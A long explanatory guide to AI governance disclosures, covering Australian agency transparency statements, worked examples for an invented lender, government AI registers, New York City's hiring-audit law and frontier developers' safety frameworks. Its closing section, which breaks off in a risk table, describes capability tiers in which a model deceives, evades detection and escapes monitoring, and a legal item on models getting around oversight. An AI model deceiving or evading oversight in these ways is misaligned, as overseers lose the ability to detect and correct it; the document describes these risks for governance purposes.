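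The sentence about the accountable executive should give their job title, a power they hold and their contact details. Under the *Standard for AI transparency statements* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, most federal agencies must publish a statement of how they use and manage AI. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) read 110 of these statements, some of them voluntary, for *AI Transparency in Practice*. Eleven did not mention an accountable official. Seven more said that the agency had appointed one but gave no role or contact details, so the public could not use the information. The Australian Research Council, by contrast, gave its official's name, phone number and email address.

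A description of where the organisation uses AI should cover the task, the people it affects and what happens as a result. The office of Australia's eSafety Commissioner wrote that it "may employ AI across various corporate and enabling functions", which doesn't make clear whether it uses any now. The Australian Federal Police described "exploring opportunities to enrich data", which, as Weatherall and colleagues point out, could mean removing noise from a recording or predicting who will commit a crime. They found statements with specific examples the most useful, such as IP Australia's explanation of an automated trade mark checker that interacts directly with the public. Fourteen bodies said they used no AI, which is an acceptable answer if true.

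The statement should also explain what the organisation counts as AI. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Australian Taxation Office excludes analytics that follow fixed rules. The paper notes that an agency can derive such rules from data and then freeze them, so a system outside the definition may still carry the biases of that data. Only 41% of the 101 statements studied defined AI. A full list of systems belongs in an AI register, but the governance statement should at least cover the uses that affect people most.

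"We assess risks throughout the AI lifecycle" is empty because any organisation could write it. Readers need to know what triggers an assessment, who carries it out and which results would lead to action. Partnership on AI suggests stating the thresholds for involving the board or an executive, or for public disclosure. It also suggests ranking harms by how many people they affect, how severe they are and whether they can be reversed. Larkfield could write: "If loan officers disagree with more than 5% of the automatic refusals they recheck in a quarter, the chief risk officer must tell the board within a week."

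Some of the least informative sentences in these statements are about human oversight. The Australian Treasury stated that it uses no AI that the public deals with directly, or that significantly affects them, without human intervention. Weatherall and colleagues found that this could mean three things: the public never deals with the AI directly, its effects are not significant, or a person steps in. Nineteen of the 110 statements repeated or paraphrased this wording, which came from the government's standard. Pan and colleagues found that agencies across the social services promised a "human in the loop" but generally did not explain how the review worked or how often the reviewer intervened. A useful description covers when a person sees a case, whether they can change the result, and which cases nobody sees, for example: "Nobody reads an application scoring below 40 unless the applicant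 asks for a review."

The item on suppliers should make clear who built the system and what the organisation doesn't know about it. "We work only with trusted partners" does neither. Larkfield could write: "We bought the model. The supplier must tell us before changing it, but has not told us which lenders' past loans it used for training." Partnership on AI also suggests explaining how contracts divide liability. An investor may want that detail, but an applicant mostly needs to know that Larkfield will not send them to the supplier.

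Many organisations cover complaints but not remedies. "We welcome feedback" offers an applicant no remedy. A better sentence gives the route, the deadline and what the person can get: "A loan officer who has not seen your application before will review it within 14 days and can approve the loan." Without the last clause, a reader might suspect that a complaint can achieve no more than an apology.

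The organisation should define what counts as an incident, report any that happened and explain what it did for the people affected. It could write, for example, "In March a software fault gave 212 applicants a score of zero. We found it after two days, reopened all 212 applications and approved 131." The usual sentence, "We have robust response procedures", gives readers none of this information. An organisation that had no incidents should say so and include its definition, because readers can't interpret the claim without knowing what would have counted.

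Measures of performance are the hardest item to write well. Partnership on AI finds that metrics for AI are at an early stage and that many effects are hard to express in numbers, so it recommends combining figures with an explanation. Organisations tend to count activities, which are easy to measure, but a refused applicant learns nothing from "98% of our staff completed AI training". It is better to report results, such as how many decisions the organisation rechecked, how it chose them, and how many were wrong. A percentage should also come with the total it is based on, since "3% of refusals" could mean three people or three thousand.

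### A weak and a strong paragraph

Here is a weak paragraph from an imaginary Larkfield statement:

> Larkfield is committed to the responsible use of AI. Our cross-functional AI Governance Council brings together leaders from risk, legal, technology and operations, and oversees a comprehensive framework in line with industry best practice. We maintain appropriate human oversight and continuously monitor our systems to ensure fair outcomes. We welcome feedback from our customers.

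And here is a strong one:

> We score every loan application with a model we bought from a supplier. Last year we received 30,000 applications, and our software refused 6,000 for scoring below 40, without anyone reading them. The chief risk officer is responsible for the model and can suspend it the same day. Every quarter, loan officers recheck a random sample of 200 of these refusals, and the credit committee reviews the results. Last year they would have approved 24 of the 800 they rechecked (3%), and we offered those 24 people a loan. Fifteen of them had under two years of credit history. We have asked the supplier to test the model again on this group, but it has not done so yet. Anyone we refuse can ask for a loan officer to review the decision, using the form we send with the refusal. Last year 410 people asked, and 57 got a loan.

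| Weak version | Strong version | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "committed to the responsible use of AI" | Describes what the model does and how many people the software refuses | See that the software refuses one applicant in five |
| A council and the departments on it | The officer who can suspend the model | Know whom to question |
| "appropriate human oversight" | Admits that nobody reads the 6,000 refused applications | Decide whether to ask for a review |
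| "continuously monitor" | Sample size, method and result | Estimate how many refusals were wrong |
| "ensure fair outcomes" | The group with most of the errors, and a test that has not happened yet | Ask next year whether it took place |
| "We welcome feedback" | How to ask for a review, and how often it succeeds | Judge whether asking is worth the effort |

Everything in the weak paragraph could be true. The strong one is more than twice as long, but none of the added text describes internal structure.

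A consumer group could use the figures in the strong version to estimate how many people Larkfield wrongly refused. If loan officers would have approved 3% of all 6,000 automatic refusals, the total is about 180, though with a sample of 800 it could plausibly be anywhere between about 110 and 250. The quarterly check found only 24 of them. The group could fairly ask why Larkfield doesn't recheck more applications from people with short credit histories.

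### Three other sets of questions

Organisations that don't want to start from Partnership on AI's draft can borrow from governments. New Zealand's business ministry, MBIE, offers a one-page checklist for deployers. Australia has a standard for its government agencies. The G7 countries set up the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, which led to a questionnaire that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs for them.

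| Question set | Written for | Status | Size | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Companies that report to investors and others | Voluntary draft | Four parts, ten disclosures | Long lists of points to consider |
| New Zealand checklist | Businesses that use AI | Voluntary | 15 items in three tiers | Accountability comes last and in general terms |
| Australian standard | Most federal agencies | Mandatory | Nine items | No separate item on decisions without a person |
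| Hiroshima framework, first version | Developers and deployers of advanced AI | Voluntary | 39 questions in seven sections | Easy to answer in general terms |

The first tier of MBIE's *AI transparency for deployers checklist* covers what a customer would want to know first: why and how the business uses AI, when people or their data come into contact with it, and when it may influence decisions about them. The second tier includes monitoring, known risks and how to complain or ask for a correction. Governance arrangements appear at the end of the third tier, along with whether the business has consulted Māori. This order makes sense for a small business whose readers are mostly its customers, though an investor would probably reverse it.

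The Australian standard is the only mandatory one of the four, so it offers the best evidence of what happens when organisations follow one. Agencies must explain why they use AI, sort their uses into set categories, describe their safeguards and give contact details for questions and safety concerns. They must write the statement in plain language and review it at least once a year. They don't have to list individual uses.

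Compliance has been patchy. The Digital Transformation Agency gave Weatherall and colleagues a list of 92 bodies that it considered bound by the rules, all of which had statements. The researchers identified another 30 bodies that might be bound but could not find statements for them. Pan and colleagues, who interpreted the rules as covering more bodies, found 101 statements and 72 bodies without one.

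Poor statements were a bigger problem than missing ones. Weatherall and colleagues describe "literal compliance", in which an agency answers each requirement without telling the reader much. The median statement in Pan and colleagues' collection had 498 words and required a college reading level, about the same level as a privacy policy ten times as long. All 101 statements discussed compliance with rules, but only 74% covered effects on the public. Agencies also borrow each other's wording. The tracker behind ANU Cybernetics' *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* marks one department's text as shared with nine other agencies.

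Both teams collected their statements before the government revised its policy in December 2025. The current standard has separate items for contact with the public and significant effects on the public, so the Treasury's sentence would no longer be enough. The agency also keeps a central list of statements, as Weatherall and colleagues had recommended. But none of the nine items specifically covers decisions that software makes alone, which the researchers had also wanted agencies to report.

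The Hiroshima questionnaire, launched in February 2025, is the most ambitious of the four. Its seven sections cover topics including risk identification, security, content labelling, safety research and the benefits of AI for society. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 submissions, which ranged from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen covered the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. These differences in scope made the submissions hard to compare. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do, and they rarely gave figures to show that their safety tests worked.

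The questions were part of the problem, because many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company could answer truthfully without explaining anything. Bogen and colleagues propose follow-up questions that would help anyone writing a governance statement: who has the authority to decide in a high-risk situation, whether the safety staff are independent of the product team, and at what point someone has to approve the system.

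The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now follows the 11 actions in the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD has revised the framework's questionnaire, so guides that mention 39 questions describe the old version. Deployers can also take part, but the OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

A deployer like Larkfield would do best to start with New Zealand's first tier, add the Australian items on safeguards and contact details, then answer Bogen and colleagues' question about authority. If it has outside investors, it can also include Partnership on AI's items on the board and on metrics.

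### How much companies disclose

The largest study of what companies publish about AI comes from the AI Company Data Initiative. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) reports its results for 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers chose more companies from sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights. Within each sector, they favoured companies with high market values and many employees, and added some that investors had nominated. The results therefore mostly describe large companies.

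The researchers collected annual reports, web pages on responsible AI, privacy policies and similar documents. A language model searched these for answers to survey questions, with instructions to record only answers that were stated explicitly. It put anything ambiguous in a separate field. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample. The initiative invited companies to correct and add to their data, but it thanks only 14 for sharing their practices directly, so nearly all the data come from public documents.

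| What companies disclosed | Share of all 2,972 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% | 1,300 |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% | 1,190 |
| At least one type of AI impact assessment | 28% | 836 |
| Use of a formal AI governance framework | 13% | 390 |
| A policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% | 370 |

One page of the study gives the share of companies using a governance framework as 28.7%, but this must be a mistake, because only one sector, communication services, scored higher than that and most were below 15%. The same page reports that nearly nine in ten companies named no framework, which fits a share of 13%. Elsewhere, the study gives 28.7% as the share of companies with an impact assessment that disclosed a human-oversight policy, so someone may have copied the wrong number.

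The other problem is that the study is inconsistent about the 7% figure for human rights impact assessments. In the summary, it is a share of the companies that reported any impact assessment, which would be about 60 companies, but in the body it is a share of all 2,972, or about 210. The body is probably right, because the five types of assessment listed in the study add up to only about 55%. If the summary were right, more than four in ten of the companies with an assessment would have reported none of the five.

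Companies were over three times as likely to disclose a board or committee as a human-oversight policy. Even fewer disclosed practical tools, with 2.7% reporting a formal registry of their AI models and 2.3% a way for employees to complain about AI. Similarly, agencies in the Australian statements asserted human oversight but didn't explain how it worked. A board committee is probably easier to write about because it already exists and looks good in an annual report.

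Some of the 87.6% of these companies that did not disclose a human-oversight policy may still have one. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO state that missing disclosure "does not confirm inaction". Thomson Reuters was less careful in its own account of the study, where it wrote that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", but the study found only that 72% did not report any. A company may carry out assessments and keep them internal, or describe them too vaguely for the language model to count.

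Weatherall and colleagues had the same difficulty. Eight agencies that used AI had statements that didn't mention an accountable official. The researchers acknowledged that these agencies might have appointed one and told only the government, but the public still had no person to contact.

An omission is more informative when the organisation had a reason to address the topic. Fourteen of the Australian statements did not address human oversight, although the standard required them to, and seven of those came from agencies that were using AI. Those seven agencies broke the disclosure rule, even if their staff oversaw the AI in practice. Similarly, if a company describes its board's oversight in detail but never mentions complaints, readers may suspect that it has no complaints process. If a company has published nothing about AI, outsiders have to ask it how it governs AI.

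Disclosing a policy also doesn't prove that an organisation follows it. The researchers did not test whether the 12.4% that reported having a policy followed it, which would take an independent check.

### A one-page minimum for small deployers

Small organisations can reasonably object that they don't have the staff for all this. Bogen and colleagues found that smaller developers often gave detailed answers about testing but had little to write about governance. They also found that small and medium-sized firms may lack the time and policy knowledge to take part.

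The objection is convincing for quarterly samples, board reports and most metrics. But the facts that the owner already knows, such as which tool the business uses and who can switch it off, fit on one page. Pinecroft is an invented letting agency with six staff, which uses a bought tool to rank people who apply to rent a home:

> **How Pinecroft uses AI (last updated December 1, 2026).** We use one AI tool that affects the public. It ranks rental applications by income, references and rental history, and we read them in that order. We rent out some homes before we reach the end of the list, so a low ranking can make you miss out on a home. The owner, Dana Ruiz, chose the tool and can stop using it at any time. We bought it from a supplier that has not shown us any test of whether it treats different groups of applicants equally. Once a month Dana ranks ten applications herself and compares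 her rankings with the tool's. In August the tool misread the income of three self-employed applicants. We ranked them again by hand, and one of them got the home. If you think we have made a mistake, you can call or write to Dana. She will read your application herself, correct any errors and reply within a week.

The page briefly covers eight of the nine items, leaving out board oversight because Pinecroft has no board. Dana could probably write it in an afternoon and update it whenever the agency changes the tool or something goes wrong. If she can't fill in a line, for instance because she doesn't know what information the ranking uses, she should ask the supplier before using the tool on anyone else.

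## Listing individual AI uses and publishing their assessments

A governance statement covers the whole organisation, but a person with a complaint usually needs to know about one system. Suppose Larkfield also uses a tool that checks approved applicants for fraud and freezes suspicious payments. Larkfield approves a woman's loan, but the tool freezes her payment. She reads the governance statement, which describes the scoring model, the chief risk officer and the quarterly checks, but not the fraud tool. She may well ask for a review of her credit score, even though it didn't cause the problem.

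An AI register would help her because it has a separate entry for each system. A good entry gives the system's purpose, its supplier and the person responsible for it. It explains what part the system plays in the decision, who it affects and when a person reviews the result. It also gives the date of the last impact assessment, a contact and the route of appeal. The woman would mainly need the last two, though other readers would use other details. For example, a journalist who finds that four lenders bought the same tool can ask all of them about a fault that one reported.

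Few companies publish anything like this, so most of the evidence on registers comes from governments.

### The UK's transparency records

The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The standard consists of a template and a public repository. Each record opens with a short plain-language summary and a contact. A longer section covers the tool's owner and supplier, the reasons for using it, its role in the decision, human review and appeals, the model and its data, and the risks and assessments.

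*Government Departments* (Murray, 2026), a minister's answer to Parliament, states that all central departments must publish records, as must the public bodies attached to them that provide front-line services or deal directly with the public. The duty covers tools that help make decisions or that interact with the public. It is set by government policy rather than law, and the government enforces it through spending controls. A team that wants money for a tool within the standard's scope must first commit to publishing a record. This should work well for new purchases, but probably less well for tools already running or those that staff build without asking for a budget.

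Making the standard mandatory greatly increased the number of records published. The official blog post *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) reports 59 records as of May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. Public bodies had therefore published only about six in the first two and a half years, when the standard was mostly voluntary. The total reached 125 by April 2026. An undated count in Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* gives 136 records from 73 bodies.

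It's hard to tell how complete the repository is. By the end of 2025 the government had met its target of publishing a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by that March. But the target did not cover the public bodies attached to the departments, or tools that had not been identified. Murray told Parliament that no single mandatory system counts all the AI tools in use across government, so there is no total to compare the 125 records with.

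### The US inventories

US federal agencies publish far more entries. Several laws and a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, require them to list their AI uses at least once a year. Each entry gives the use's purpose, its stage of development and whether the agency considers it "high-impact", which roughly means that its output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. For high-impact uses, agencies also report on matters such as testing, impact assessments and appeals.

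The 2025 inventory has 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of these uses, about half. The growth rate is uncertain because ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives about 2,133 uses for 2024, which would make the increase 69% instead of 105%.

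NASA's listed AI uses rose from about 18 to 425, more than a fifth of the overall increase on GovExec's figures. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the overall rise probably came from both better reporting and more AI, as well as from NASA.

Two gaps in the inventories matter more to affected people. The first is that agencies vary substantially in how many uses they disclose as high-impact, FedScoop reports. An agency that applies the label sparingly will look less risky than a stricter one and have fewer questions to answer about testing and appeals. The second is that common commercial products mostly aren't listed individually. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls listing every instance of them "impracticable" and asks agencies to certify that such uses exist, though agencies must still list any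 that are high-impact. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from this certification. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* is among those calling for better inventories.

### Canada's published assessments

Canada publishes assessments as well as a list. Before using software to make or help make administrative decisions, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system's risks and what the department is doing to reduce them. The resulting score places the system on one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements. IRIU's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a data catalogue's description of the tool, lists the factors behind the score, including the system's design, the algorithm, the type of decision, its impact and the data.

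Departments post the detailed results of their assessments on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. One assessment covers automation tools that help process applications from privately sponsored refugees. Another covers a proposed pilot of a staffing tool called Knockri, so Canada assesses at least some systems before deciding whether to adopt them permanently. All the assessments are meant to be on the portal, but Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that only some are.

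Canada's separate AI register, published in November 2025, lists 409 systems. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes it as an early version that officials assembled from existing material, such as the impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. This was quick, but it probably over-represents systems that someone had already asked about. Scassa wants each entry to link to the system's assessment, which would also make missing assessments easy to spot.

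*Bureaucratic Silences*, which analysed all 409 entries, argues that a register's design shapes what the public can hold officials accountable for, so a register isn't a neutral picture of what a government does. For example, if a register has a field for the supplier but none for how often staff overrule the software, readers will ask about the supplier. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* promises a second version of the register by the end of 2026. That version is meant to cover training, data, accountability, measures of success, and the detection and reduction of bias.

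### A test of mandatory disclosure in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has covered private employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates or choose employees for promotion. Each year, an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates that it uses the tool.

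The audits compare results for people of different sexes and ethnic groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. US regulators generally treat anything below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city sets no minimum ratio.

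In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested the law a few months after it took effect. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed. They did not apply for any jobs.

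| Employers | Number searched | Posted a bias audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The real number of notices may be higher, because the law lets employers send them by mail or email after someone applies. The students may also have missed documents that were hard to find on a website. When the researchers followed up by email, 26 employers replied, which turned up two more audits. Still, an ordinary applicant probably won't find an audit that a trained student couldn't find in half an hour.

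A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues found more audits but not many more employers. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024, and collected 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software, which often includes some automated screening. The city has no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced each audit with the next. One report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy.

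### Why a missing notice is hard to interpret

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so these numbers don't mean that 95% of them broke it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those a person reached.

Two employers could buy the same scoring tool and interview every candidate twice. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and each interview 30%, so it must publish an audit. The second gives the score 30% and each interview 35%, so it does not have to publish one as long as it never uses the score to overrule the interviewers. Neither a researcher nor a candidate who applied to both employers could see this difference from outside.

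Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders see no audit or notice and cannot tell whether the law required one. They list seven possible explanations, only some of which are legal. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit and have kept it private, may have notified candidates directly, or may have posted the documents where nobody can find them.

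Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers. Of the 267 employers with jobs in New York, 14 had posted audits. The compliance rate would be 70% if 20 of the 267 used tools that the law covers, but 7% if 200 did. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

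The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, people working in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial motive to withhold poor results. Publishing one could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs much more than the city's maximum penalty for one continuing violation, which is about $547,500 a year.

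The state comptroller, New York's public auditor, then examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 audit, the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, but 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

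Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The city was therefore checking employers that had tried to comply. Those that published nothing faced little risk unless someone complained, and a candidate who receives no notice has little reason to complain.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a weak defence, since the law makes such evidence very hard to find and the department had barely looked for it. The department agreed to 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It rejected what was probably the most important recommendation, to look systematically for violations that nobody had complained about.

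The department may have become tougher since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division. The firm advises employers to inventory their automated hiring tools.

### Deciding what to list and publish

An organisation choosing which uses to list should avoid a test like New York's, which depends on how much weight staff say they give a score, and go by what each tool is for, which is easier to check. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns information about job seekers into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. A voluntary register could similarly list every tool that can affect what happens to an individual and every tool the public deals with directly. The organisation can cover spell-checkers,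 meeting summarisers and similar tools in a single line, much as OMB does with common commercial software.

The register should also list what the organisation doesn't use AI for. A one-line statement such as "We use no software to rank or reject job applicants" removes most of the doubt that New York's researchers faced. The wording has to be exact. Some employers in the study stated that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but the law can still apply to a tool that an employer relies on only in part.

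**Full assessment or summary.** A full assessment lets outsiders check the reasoning. Suppose a department gets a low impact level because it answered that a refusal is easy to reverse. A lawyer who handles appeals can point out that an appeal takes a year, but only if the answer is published along with the level. But few applicants will read a long questionnaire, some answers may contain security details or a supplier's secrets, and staff may write less frankly if they know everything will become public.

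New York's law requires only a summary. Most reports were tables of rates and ratios with little explanation, and Wright and colleagues judged that none explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. For a system that makes or shapes decisions about people, it seems best to publish the full assessment with a half-page summary in plain language at the top. For a minor tool, the summary alone is enough. If the organisation has to withhold part of the full assessment, the summary should still give the most serious finding, what changed as a result and what remains unsolved.

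A pilot can cause someone to lose a loan or a job as easily as a finished system can, so it belongs in the register from the first day it affects a real case. Its entry should give the start and end dates and the number of people involved. Untried ideas can go in a separate list so that readers don't mistake them for working systems.

Most employers that use hiring tools rent them from suppliers, and most deployers of other AI probably do the same. Deployers should list these tools and name the supplier. A supplier's test can't replace the deployer's assessment, because the deployer chose the cut-offs. In New York, several employers posted the same report as their supplier, so the 18 posted audits included only 13 different ones. The entry should also state which facts come from the supplier, because a deployer often can't check them.

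### Larkfield's register entry

Larkfield's entry for its scoring model could look like this. The supplier's name is invented too.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Loan application score. In use. Entry updated December 1, 2026. |
| Purpose | To estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. |
| Owner | The chief risk officer, who can suspend the model the same day. |
| Supplier | Tarn Analytics. It has not told us which lenders' past loans it used to train the model. |
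| Role in the decision | We fast-track applications scoring above 70. A loan officer reads those from 40 to 70. Our software refuses those below 40. |
| People affected | Everyone who applies for a loan. Last year 30,000 people applied, and the software refused 6,000 of them. |
| Human review | Nobody reads an application scoring below 40 unless the applicant asks or it is one of the 200 refusals we recheck each quarter. |
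| Last assessment | September 14, 2026, by our compliance team. The score is less reliable for people with under two years of credit history. We have asked the supplier to test this group again, but it has not done so yet. The full assessment is attached. |
| Next assessment | By September 2027, or sooner if the supplier changes the model. |
| Appeal | Use the form we send with a refusal. A loan officer who has not seen your application will review it within 14 days and can approve the loan. Last year 410 people asked and 57 got a loan. |
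| Contact | Lending reviews team, 303-555-0142. |

A cautious manager would most want to cut the line on the last assessment. But that line is also the most useful one for someone with 18 months of credit history who has just been refused, because it gives them a specific reason to ask for a review.

The fraud check needs its own entry, with a different owner and phone number, so the woman with the frozen payment can reach someone able to release it. Under the two entries, Larkfield could add: "We also use AI to route phone calls and summarise meetings. We do not use it to rank or reject job applicants."

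## Publishing a safety framework for the most capable models

In a safety framework, a developer states in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, what safeguards each level of capability requires, and who decides whether to go ahead. The framework is mostly about models that don't exist yet, whereas an AI register lists systems that an organisation already uses. Only the largest developers are legally required to publish a safety framework.

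Developers write safety frameworks early because a company with a finished model has strong reasons to release it. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and then finds that it could help someone with a biology degree make a dangerous virus. If the company has already published which safeguards such a model needs, its staff, regulators and journalists can hold it to them. Otherwise, it has to choose a standard when a strict one would cost it the most.

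### From voluntary policies to a legal duty

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to September 2023. OpenAI's followed on December 18, 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publishing frameworks for severe risks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*.

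Anthropic's first policy consisted largely of if-then rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Lawmakers then built on these policies. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their systems and others independently verify their safety claims. SB 53 made publication compulsory but left out independent audits. Anthropic was the first major company to publish its plan for complying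 with the law, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

### What a framework has to cover

The required contents are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a part of SB 53. A large frontier developer must describe how it approaches:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
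2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report
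7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that all this happens
10. managing risks from its own internal use of models, including a model getting around oversight

The law sets no minimum for any of the ten items, so a company could probably cover the fifth with a sentence about occasional outside advice.

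The EU Code of Practice is more specific about levels of risk. Signatories define capability tiers for each risk and state the safeguards that each tier requires. They estimate when their models will reach higher tiers, and say when during a model's development they will run extra tests. They must always consider four risks: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

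A developer can satisfy both sets of rules with one document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a free template with a key that shows which parts come from the EU Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither.

| Part of METR's template | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| 1. Risk assessment and mitigation process | The risks, the tiers, how the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, and when it expects to reach higher tiers |
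| 2. Safety and security mitigations | Safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights |
| 3. Standards for model evaluations | Who runs the tests, with what resources, and how rigorous they are |
| 4. Post-market monitoring | How the developer watches a released model, and what access outside evaluators get |
| 5. Model reports | What each report contains, when the developer updates it, and reports on internal use |
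| 6. Risk responsibility | Who oversees, owns and checks the work, and who responds to incidents |
| 7. Transparency | Which records the developer keeps and what it publishes |
| 8. Updating the framework | What triggers a review, and a log of changes |

The template's most useful example is a tier for cyber attacks. It covers a model that could carry out damaging attacks on its own at no greater cost than hiring human experts. METR measures this by whether the model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking capabilities.

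The template also schedules lighter tests during development, such as at each doubling of effective computing power or before new teams get access. METR doesn't present any of this as an ideal, and warns that the sample safeguards may not be enough for their tier. But an expert could read the eight-hour figure and argue that it should be four, which they couldn't do with a tier defined only as "significant cyber capability".

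### OpenAI's framework of May 2026

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The document is the company's official safety framework in California and the public summary of a framework that OpenAI must give to the AI Office in the EU.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident. These figures are close to those in SB 53, but the law also counts serious injuries. An attack that blinded 60 people and killed none would meet the legal test but not OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's definition probably still covers such an attack, because the word "including" makes the figures examples of severe harm instead of a minimum.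 But readers can't tell what else OpenAI would count.

OpenAI addresses the same four risks as the EU Code. It has a three-tier scale for three of them:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Gives help that is publicly available anyway, or technical help with known methods of attack | Removes the obstacles that keep small groups from attacking on a large scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
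| CBRN | Adds little to a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person |
| Loss of control | Completes multi-step tasks below expert level, and deceives only when heavily prompted | Works at about expert level on long tasks, and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control |

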